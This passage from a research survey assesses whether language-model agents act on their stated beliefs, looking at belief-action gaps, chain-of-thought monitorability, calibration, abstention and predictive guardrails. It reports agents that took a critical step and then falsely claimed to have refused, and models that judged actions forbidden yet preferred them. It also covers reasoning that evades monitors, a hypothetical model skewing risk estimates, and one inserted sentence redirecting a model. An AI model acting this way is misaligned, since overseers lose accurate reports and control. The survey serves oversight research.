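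To estimate beliefs, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact from the activity inside a network (its activations). The probes looked for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that would make the model's own moves look most sensible. With a decoded belief $q(s)$ and an inferred value $g(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap is

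$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[g(s,a)\big]$$

In Okcu and colleagues' constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. An agent that knew its exact position could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than the value of moving up. The formula leaves out this 1.39, the value of the missing knowledge, because an agent isn't at fault for failing to act on what it doesn't know.

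| Average per decision | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less certain. In states not used to train the probes, they identified the exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent afterwards. So the model did not improve by working out more precisely where it was. The probes were applied to the last few words of its reasoning, which may encode little besides the decision.

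Part of the drop may come from how the gap was measured. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the choices made before reasoning and another to the choices made after it. The first set predicted 29 per cent of unseen choices and the second 45 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Values that fit the moves better will tend to show a smaller gap.

A control experiment is more convincing. In a related four-room grid, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best possible moves instead of the moves the model made, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. The activations thus contained enough information to rank the moves almost perfectly, and the model's behaviour often ignored that ranking. (A probe can find information that a network never uses, so this doesn't explain why.)

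#### When the model made up its mind

Okcu and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model answer at once. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text contained an identifiable statement of the final choice, and the preference had almost always stopped changing before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. They cite two other 2026 studies in which reasoning models settled on an answer well before they stopped writing.

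For an overseer, this means that the second half of a written deliberation may have little to do with the choice. It doesn't quite prove that the text has no bearing on the choice, because the model's preferences strengthened gradually. Even when the model gave its current favourite a probability above 0.9, it still switched later 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers also asked the model six questions about its surroundings, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. If beliefs drove its choices, we would expect some of its answers to change when its preferred move changed. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model dropped a best move for a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three failures that the researchers chose as illustrations, the model reported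 that the way was blocked but moved into the wall anyway.

Three selected cases cannot give a failure rate. The model also answered the questions in separate runs, so it may have used the information about the wall when answering but not when moving. This possibility is a problem for inspection too, because an overseer who questions an agent may get a good answer that played no part in the decision.

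The reported beliefs still had some predictive value. Okcu and colleagues built a monitor to predict when the model would soon abandon a best move, and adding the reported beliefs raised the monitor's score from 0.273 to 0.334. Random guessing would score 0.066.

#### Changing the text changed the move

Some results support the case for all-language hybrids. When the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and the reasoning from another, it mostly followed the reasoning. It gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move originally made on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the text. Early text mostly describes the grid, so written descriptions may matter as well as written conclusions.

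Adding a sentence that asserted another move was correct could also change the model's preferred move. It did so every time when the model's confidence in its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that confidence was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. By contrast, pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with a particular move worked no better than pushing them in a random direction.

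The text therefore affects what the model does, which Wen needs if people are to correct an agent by editing its sentences. However, the added sentence named a move without giving evidence for it, so the experiment shows that the model follows written conclusions, not that it works out actions from written beliefs. It also gives some support to Wen's worry about outsiders manipulating the text, since one unsupported line was usually enough to change what the model did.

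The study tested only one small model on one simple task. The model could see the whole grid, so the "uncertainty" in the table describes what the probes could decode rather than doubt about the world. None of the moves was dangerous. A stronger model might never hit a wall, or it might settle on its move even earlier. The study shows that a language model's actions can fail to match its beliefs and gives a way to measure the mismatch, but we can't assume that its figure of 0.268 applies to a hybrid.

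### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

*Says Block, Still Acts* bears more directly on safety. It tested three larger open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, in a simulated workspace where each model received a task, some facts and a set of tools. Each scenario appeared in two forms. In one, the model had to judge a proposed action as ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it had to choose what to do next.

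The important cases were those where the action was possible but broke the workspace's policy, for example because someone had not consented. In 60 held-out cases of this kind, each model sometimes correctly judged the action as BLOCK but still preferred to take it.

| Model | Correctly judged BLOCK, but preferred the action |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 16 of 60 |
| Gemma | 60 of 60 |
| Mistral | 35 of 60 |

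"Preferred" here means that the model scored the forbidden action higher than the alternatives in a fixed list. The researchers did not count actions the models carried out freely. Gemma's result is so uniform that the test's format may have contributed to it.

The evidence suggests that the model still has information about the safety problem when it chooses, so losing that information probably doesn't explain the gap between its judgments and its choices. A probe trained only on the judging form could distinguish safe from unsafe cases in the choosing form. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 88 per cent of the time for Qwen, 84 per cent for Gemma and 76 per cent for Mistral, at the best point the researchers found in each network.

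Next they intervened on each model's activations, using one direction that reliably pushed its judgement towards BLOCK and another that pushed its choice away from the forbidden action. At the standard strength, the judgement direction affected the choice only 1 to 4 per cent as much as the choice direction did. They then put the judgement and the choice into one continuous text, with the word BLOCK written out before the choice. Strengthening the internal judgement still had no more effect on the later choice than a random push of the same size. The models evidently contained the relevant knowledge, but it had little effect on which action they preferred.

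Changing the written verdict in the prompt from ALLOW to BLOCK, however, moved all three models clearly away from the forbidden action. Another test, on Mistral, replaced the model's internal state with one from a matching scenario with the opposite policy. The model's choice barely shifted unless the swap also changed the written verdict, in which case it shifted a lot.

This suggests a use for the all-language design, in which Wen's agents would routinely write down their constraints and assessments. A judgement may do little if it stays inside the network, but writing it into the prompt makes it an input to the next step. Still, a preference can shift without reversing, and a safety constraint is weak if it only makes a forbidden action less attractive.

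### Does written reasoning reflect the computation behind an answer?

An all-language hybrid's log resembles a chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) notes that chains of thought appeal to safety researchers, who can read them to check on a model, but concludes that they are not always faithful.

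More capable models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that would make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing anything down, which lets a model leave out the important steps, and controlling the content of the reasoning, which might let it write whatever looks acceptable. Models that predict text better were also better at reasoning without writing, as were models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning.

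The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This conclusion is more about what a monitor can rely on than about how often models mislead anyone, because a model that can do something won't necessarily do it.

Recent models fit this trend. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the hope in Wen's framework paper that hybrids would benefit as language models improved. Although better models should write more accurate beliefs, they will also depend less on writing them.

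Training may reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor, so it does not teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one they had trained to evade a monitor. It also helped with models they had not degraded.

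A developer could adapt the method to a hybrid by rewarding written beliefs that predict the agent's next action. This would make the log more useful for forecasting, but it would not show whether the beliefs caused the action, because an agent that chose first and then wrote down a matching belief would also earn the reward. Forecasting might be enough for an overseer who only wants warning of the next action, but editing a belief can correct the agent only if its beliefs cause its actions.

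### When a program makes the choice

Most of these results concern a language model that chooses its own actions. In the numerical design, a program chooses the action, so the link from recorded belief to action is built in.

This is a strong reply. Consider the three walks into a wall. The model could report correctly that the way was blocked. If a program had put that report into the agent's beliefs, with a B table in which walking into a wall gets the agent nowhere, it would have scored the move poorly and chosen another. The same goes for *Says Block, Still Acts*. In 111 of its 180 test cases the model made the right judgement and preferred the wrong action. A few lines of code that refused any action judged BLOCK would have stopped every one of those 111, without anyone having to fix the model's preferences. (The program would need to ask for the judgement each time, and a model that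 wrongly answered ALLOW would still get through.)

An active inference agent that draws its plans at random also has a belief-action gap, but the gap can be calculated from the program without a probe. The greenhouse controller waits 29 per cent of the time although waiting scores 0.88 worse than watering, so it loses about 0.26 on average. Raising the precision to 8 cuts this loss to less than 0.001.

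In the experiments by Okcu and colleagues, a model's answers to their questions might have played no part in its moves. A numerical hybrid avoids this problem because the program queries the model and uses its answer, so the recorded estimate is by definition the one the program used.

#### What the program cannot account for

The reply does not explain where the estimate came from. The laboratory assistant took the fast plan as long as it put the risk of a spill below about 8 per cent. Suppose a language model supplies that estimate and tends to favour fast plans. If it reports 7 per cent when its other computations point to 10, the program will select the fast plan, and an inspector who redoes the sums will find nothing wrong. The belief-action gap will be zero because the distortion happened before the belief entered the record.

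There is no evidence that language models skew their estimates in this way inside hybrids. But OpenAI's finding about control over written reasoning makes the possibility harder to dismiss, and an unintentional error of the same size would do as much damage. A calibration test, which compares many estimates with outcomes, could expose a consistent bias. For rare accidents this may take a very long time, and the most informative cases are the accidents themselves.

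The program also can't score a plan that it never received. An easy partial remedy is to include a few fixed plans on every list, such as waiting, stopping or asking a person. If asking had been on the list, the laboratory assistant would not have chosen to pour in the base, because asking has a recalculated score of −0.39, against 0.26 for pouring. The fixed plans still need scores, and if the language model supplies those too, it could make asking look useless. A fixed rule for when to ask would be safer, though less flexible.

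What happens after the choice can also go unexplained. In Prakki's research assistant, the active inference program chooses a prompt or a search, and other language models then do the work. An overseer can see from the record why the program chose a certain prompt, but not what the models did with it. The broader the actions on the program's list, the less an overseer learns from the link between belief and action. For example, an overseer can predict much more about what will be done when the chosen action is "add one microlitre of base" than when it is "fix the software".

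### Reading the network instead of its reports

The remaining opacity is inside the language model, so progress in interpretability could reduce it. The most optimistic recent work concerns neurons, the individual units that make up much of a network. For years, many researchers thought it was hopeless to study most neurons individually because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

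*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this view was mostly mistaken. The essay counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these directions had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

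Other groups have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a network's workings can be described about as concisely using its neurons as using the features that researchers train separate models to extract. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospel writer John, but promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

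Understanding a model's parts is not enough to understand its decisions, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But an auditor may still have to examine many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A small average rise in error could also hide a large change in a particular answer, which matters to someone overseeing a greenhouse or a laboratory.

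*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay, includes objections from two experts. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Both objections are compatible with the measurements, just as a person can know what nearly every word in a language means and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

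For hybrids, it is more useful to ask whether neurons help people find problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons from open-weight models to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Steering a model with the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods, which matters because the other experiments found a lot of information that was easy to decode but hard to use to control a model.

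Such tools would be comparatively easy to apply to a numerical hybrid, because the language model in it answers narrow questions with only a number or two. Suppose the model gave a note about drooping leaves a probability of 0.9. An auditor could look for the neurons that contributed most to that estimate, switch them off and see whether it changed. The auditor could be reassured if the estimate depended on neurons concerned with wilting, but should investigate further if it depended on the gardener's name.

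Progress of this kind would also weaken one of Wen's reasons for preferring written beliefs, that interpretability looked too expensive and complicated to scale. An overseer who could read a belief from the network would have less need for the model's own account of it. But the evidence from the grid and the workspace suggests that the overseer would still have to check whether that belief influenced the action.

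## Experiments on whether language models track their uncertainty

An agent can base all its actions on its beliefs and still be much too confident in them. Proponents claim that a hybrid tracks what it does not know, so it will investigate, ask or hold back instead of acting on a guess. They can argue that this caution needs no separate rule, because expected free energy (G) already rewards gaining information. But G depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, and in a hybrid many of those come from a language model.

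### Three things an agent can be unsure about

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) uses a cup of tea to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wonders whether the tea has milk in it is unsure about a hidden state, while someone who wonders what milky tea tastes like is unsure about a parameter of their model, such as an entry in A. A third kind is uncertainty about the model's structure, or whether it contains the right states and connections. The greenhouse controller could be unsure whether the soil is dry (a state), how often its sensor is right (a parameter), or whether the leaves are drooping for a reason unrelated to water (structure).

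The version of G in the greenhouse example rewards only information about hidden states. Other versions add a novelty term, which rewards information about parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) lists novelty alongside risk and ambiguity. The term can reward an action only if the agent treats its parameters as uncertain. The greenhouse controller treats the sensor's 0.9 as certain, so it assigns no value to testing the sensor, however worn the sensor is.

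Neither version rewards an agent for finding out that its model has the wrong structure. Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that their agent has already learned which states and observations exist. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that rewards actions that help tell competing models apart. Its simulated agent looks at coloured balls to discover a hidden rule, eliminating unlikely rules along the way. But the agent starts with a model of the game and a set of possible rules, and Friston and colleagues call the method a partial solution. With this method, an agent could discover root rot in the greenhouse plants only if root rot was already one of its hypotheses.

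An agent that lacks the true explanation can become more confident as the evidence gets stranger. Suppose the controller gives dry soil a probability of 50 per cent, and a gardener then reports black spots on the leaves. The controller gives that report a probability of 0.001 if the soil is dry and 0.0001 if it is moist. Neither state explains the spots, but Bayes' rule only compares the two, so the belief in dry soil rises to 91 per cent and the controller waters. The poor fit shows up in the variational free energy, which can't fall below 7.5 for this report, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary sensor reading. A designer could make the program call a person when the value stays that high, but minimising G does not trigger that call by itself.

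A language model could help an agent diagnose a sick plant by suggesting root rot as a possible cause. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had language models play Twenty Questions with no fixed list of animals. After each answer, their system filtered the candidates and added new ones. This departs from strict Bayesian updating, but it lets an agent consider possibilities that its designer never listed.

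### How five answers can turn a guess into near-certainty

Suppose the controller again puts the probability of dry soil at 50 per cent when a gardener's note says that the leaves are drooping. Leaves droop from too much or too little water, and in this greenhouse the note is equally likely in either case, so the evidence is 1-to-1. The language model reports that it is 4-to-1 in favour of dry soil. As a safeguard, the program asks the model the same question five times, gets 4-to-1 each time, and treats the answers as five independent pieces of evidence.

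| What the program counts | Odds that the soil is dry | Belief that the soil is dry |
|---|---|---|
| The true evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One answer from the model | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Five answers, treated as independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's arithmetic is correct, but the resulting confidence is unjustified. The model's mistaken ratio raises the belief from 50 to 80 per cent, and counting one note five times raises it further, to its final value.

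The false confidence also makes the agent less cautious. When it is 50 per cent sure that the soil is dry, it has 0.69 nats of uncertainty left to resolve, so looking more closely could be worthwhile. At 99.9 per cent, it has only 0.008 nats left and almost no reason to check. Even if it did check, three "moist" sensor readings in a row would leave it 58 per cent sure that the soil was dry.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that models tend to repeat their errors when they answer the same question again. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.1 answers with independent errors. The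 answers scattered independently around the model's own wrong estimate, and combining thirty of them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If they had scattered around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 per cent.

The models in that experiment were fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off, but there is some similar evidence from larger ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra answers all repeated the original error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 per cent of a set of hard science questions for every person who ran the test. Some of that agreement came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions in the list, which can also make repeated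 answers agree without being right.

### How good are the stated probabilities?

The example would do less harm if the model's 4-to-1 were usually about right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calibration by asking 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and requesting a probability with each answer. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or careful arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25 per cent scores 0.1875.

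Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fairly new model, came last at 0.367. The best results are encouraging, although the Brier score depends on knowing the answers as well as on calibration.

A model that scores well on one task may not score well on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authorship and stated their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4 gave almost the same confidence every time, about 88 out of 100, so its confidence was little use for judging any particular answer. Someone building a hybrid would need to test the model on the questions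 it will receive from the hybrid, in the same wording. Wording matters because, in the study of self-reported confidence, rephrasing the request moved between 4 and 9 per cent of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

### Do the models obey Bayes' rule?

Filbry and colleagues tested how well models update their beliefs, separately from what they know about the world. They invented worlds of fictional proteins and gave each model the exact probability of every experimental result for every type of protein. The model then chose experiments and updated its beliefs about which protein it had. Without a reasoning mode, models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an exact Bayesian program. With reasoning, newer models came very close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout.

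In a harder version, no simple formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up output. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models without these aids. After a series of coin flips, the smaller models' probability estimates stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models were better at inferring what type of person had rated a set of films, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the person's next rating.

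Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need a strict outer program to update their beliefs for them. That weakens one reason for building a hybrid, but their results also support keeping an explicit record of beliefs. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers were often inconsistent, as when a model gives 60 per cent to an event and 50 per cent to its opposite. Within a single chat, inconsistencies fell to 10 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma. They therefore recommend a lighter program that still stores beliefs between conversations and lets people inspect them.

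This is a concern for the numerical design, which tends to ask the language model many narrow questions in separate calls. The calls are easy to audit, but the model can't see its earlier answers, so its estimates may be inconsistent. A designer could ask for related estimates in one call and have the program check them for consistency.

The protein test also gave the models the correct likelihoods, so it didn't test the step that failed in the greenhouse example. In a hybrid, the language model often has to supply the likelihoods itself. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) tried multiplying a model's likelihoods for each remark in a negotiation to infer what the other side wanted, but the resulting beliefs got worse as evidence accumulated.

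An explicit update can still prevent other mistakes. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, its estimate fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. A program that combined the prior with the new evidence got 0.74. The greenhouse's simple version of Bayes' rule would have stayed at 0.96, because equally strong evidence on each side cancels. The best answer depends on what the probability is supposed to measure, and an explicit program at least records which measure was chosen.

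### Do agents know when not to act?

Good probability estimates matter for safety only if they lead to restraint. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint in 17 frontier models running in four agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its requests. The test used 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act in one version, while a single change in the other makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so always acting or always refusing earns zero, and deciding at random whether to act earns at most 25 per cent.

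The table gives the average over the 17 models for each of the eight reasons not to act, calculated from the published scores.

| Why the agent should not act | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|
| Two pieces of evidence conflict | 28% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| The stakes are too high to proceed | 36% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% |
| A necessary detail is missing | 51% |
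| A risk emerges during the task | 55% |
| A critical tool fails | 56% |
| The available tools can't do the job | 67% |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. On average, models acted correctly 81 per cent of the time and held back correctly 59 per cent of the time. They were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back.

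In 115 runs (2.6 per cent of those where the agent should have held back), the agent took a critical step or delivered what it should have withheld, then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 did this in about one run in ten on tasks that could change something. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These cases are rare but especially bad for oversight, because a supervisor who read only the final message would think nothing had happened.

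None of these agents used active inference, so the results do not show how a hybrid would perform, but they do suggest that information gain would not be enough. In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on anyway. In a numerical hybrid, a program would choose the action, which could help, but the language model would still have to turn a finding such as "the two records disagree" into probabilities that reflect the disagreement.

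### A gate that blocks weak answers

A designer could instead put a check between the model and the world. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with an automatic gate. The gate averages three measurements, each from 0 to 1: how far three answers to the same question agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and how many of its words appear in the supplied text (C). It then blocks the answer if

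$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

(A and C here are unrelated to the tables of an active inference agent.) Hintsanen tested the parts separately and together on 50 questions. The results for GPT-4o-mini show what each part contributed.

| System | Wrongly answered when sources conflicted | Wrongly declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Instruction only | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
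| Gate only | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The gate failed when two sources disagreed because the model consistently gave one source's answer. Its answers agreed with each other, survived rewording, and used words from the text. In the cases that got through, the three measurements were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, and even those minimum values give a score of 0.54, just low enough to pass. An invented answer with no supporting text would also pass, with a score of 0.33 under the same formula, if the model repeated it perfectly. The gate detects inconsistent answers, so it can't stop a model that invents the same answer each time. Asking the greenhouse question five times failed to expose the mistaken ratio for the same reason.

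Across three models, the combined system responded correctly, including by refusing when it should, 96 to 98 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone did equally well on the 50 questions. The gate was more useful with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 of 100 further questions with no supporting text, while the gate blocked every answer. All three models are old, and ten questions of each type are too few to give precise rates.

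The drawbacks of this caution are that the combined system declined one in ten answerable questions with the two stronger models and needed about 22 calls to the language model per question. At that rate, a hybrid that needed 50 estimates to compare its plans would make 1,100 calls before acting.

### Correcting the model from outside

Defenders of hybrids can reply that a language model need not be well calibrated if the program around it corrects its numbers, for example by fitting the likelihoods to data, combining different sources, or widening the uncertainty.

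The most direct remedy is to fit the program to past records. Suppose the greenhouse has records of past notes and of how wet the soil turned out to be. If the model gave five answers of 4-to-1 equally often for moist and dry soil, that pattern carries no information, and the fitted program correctly keeps its belief at 50 per cent. Fitting corrects both the ratio and the repeated counting because it treats the five answers as a single observation.

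The best evidence for fitting uncertainty estimates comes from *Language as a Sensor* (2026), which turned verbal descriptions of an object's location into probabilities. A system with calibrated uncertainty assigned 22.3 per cent of its probability to the exact location, compared with 13 per cent for the best general-purpose model. Overconfident estimates could shift most of the probability to the wrong area, and the system could not then recover.

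Developers can also train the language model itself. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced a standard measure of calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. Training may work so well partly because the model already has the information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated signals of accuracy inside models, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to those signals. Similarly, the beliefs that researchers decoded from models moving around a grid did not always reach the output.

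Fitting works less well when the errors differ from case to case. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct their models, which removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question. Fitting also needs many measurements when the risk is small. A greenhouse can collect hundreds of soil measurements cheaply, but a laboratory would need a great many assays to find out whether a predicted spill risk of 0.1 per cent was really 1 per cent.

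Combining sources helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled this figure from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three-company panel still had the highest accuracy on the main test. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges share errors. For the greenhouse, a second soil sensor would probably add more than a second language model, because the sensor's errors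 are unlikely to coincide with the first model's misreading of a gardener's note.

Widening uncertainty requires less knowledge of what went wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) raises each likelihood to a power, and a power below 1 makes overlapping evidence count for less. With a power of 0.2, the greenhouse's five answers count as one, and the belief falls from 99.9 to 80 per cent. Reaching the correct 50 per cent would require a power of zero, which means ignoring the model. The power used in the paper was chosen on the same questions as its reported results, so the evidence for the benefit is weak.

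The negotiation study is less favourable. It tested many ways of softening the likelihoods over 1,054 turns of dialogue. Scores improved only because the beliefs moved closer to giving every possibility the same probability, and no setting scored better than equal probabilities would. Someone also has to choose how much to soften the likelihoods, as with the radius that protects DR-FREE against model errors. If the language model's estimates contain no useful information, softening can only correct the agent's overconfidence, and the agent will then keep asking people questions that the language model was supposed to answer.

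## Experiments on checking predicted consequences before acting

A hybrid must predict a plan's consequences to score it, and a language model may supply that prediction. In 2026, several groups tested a similar step in ordinary language-model agents. A model predicts the consequences of a proposed action, and the system uses the prediction to help decide whether the agent carries it out. Researchers call these systems predictive guardrails.

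Guardrails that check predicted consequences only partly resemble a hybrid of a language model and active inference. A hybrid ranks plans by expected free energy, whereas a guardrail usually takes one proposed action and checks its predicted result against a list of rules. The guardrail has no information-gain term, and without a preference distribution it can't weigh a small risk against a large benefit. Most guardrails also reread the history at each step instead of carrying beliefs forward. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a language model's predictions are good enough to act on than about active inference.

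### Prediction as advice and prediction as a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents in three settings. In the baseline, the agent simply acted. In the advice setting, it could ask a language model to predict the result of a proposed action, and could ignore the answer. In the gate setting, a program sent proposed actions to the predictor, blocked those rated too risky, and asked the agent for a revised action, which had to pass the same check. By default, the same model chose the actions and predicted their results.

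The agents worked in two simulated environments. One had digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and records the agent could use and where it could send information. The other had household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. This table gives the results for the digital workflows, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Acting model | Safety adherence: baseline | Advice | Gate | Task completion: baseline | Gate |
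|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate raised adherence for all four models, but three of them completed less of their work. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance, because Qwen's three baseline scores in the study range from 76.8 to 78.8.

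Advice had much less effect. Agents asked for it in 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions were changed to safe ones never exceeded 20 per cent. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to carry out the action they had already prepared. One filed a compliance report on that basis, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

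For the household tasks, the most useful measure is the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks.

| Acting model | Baseline | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

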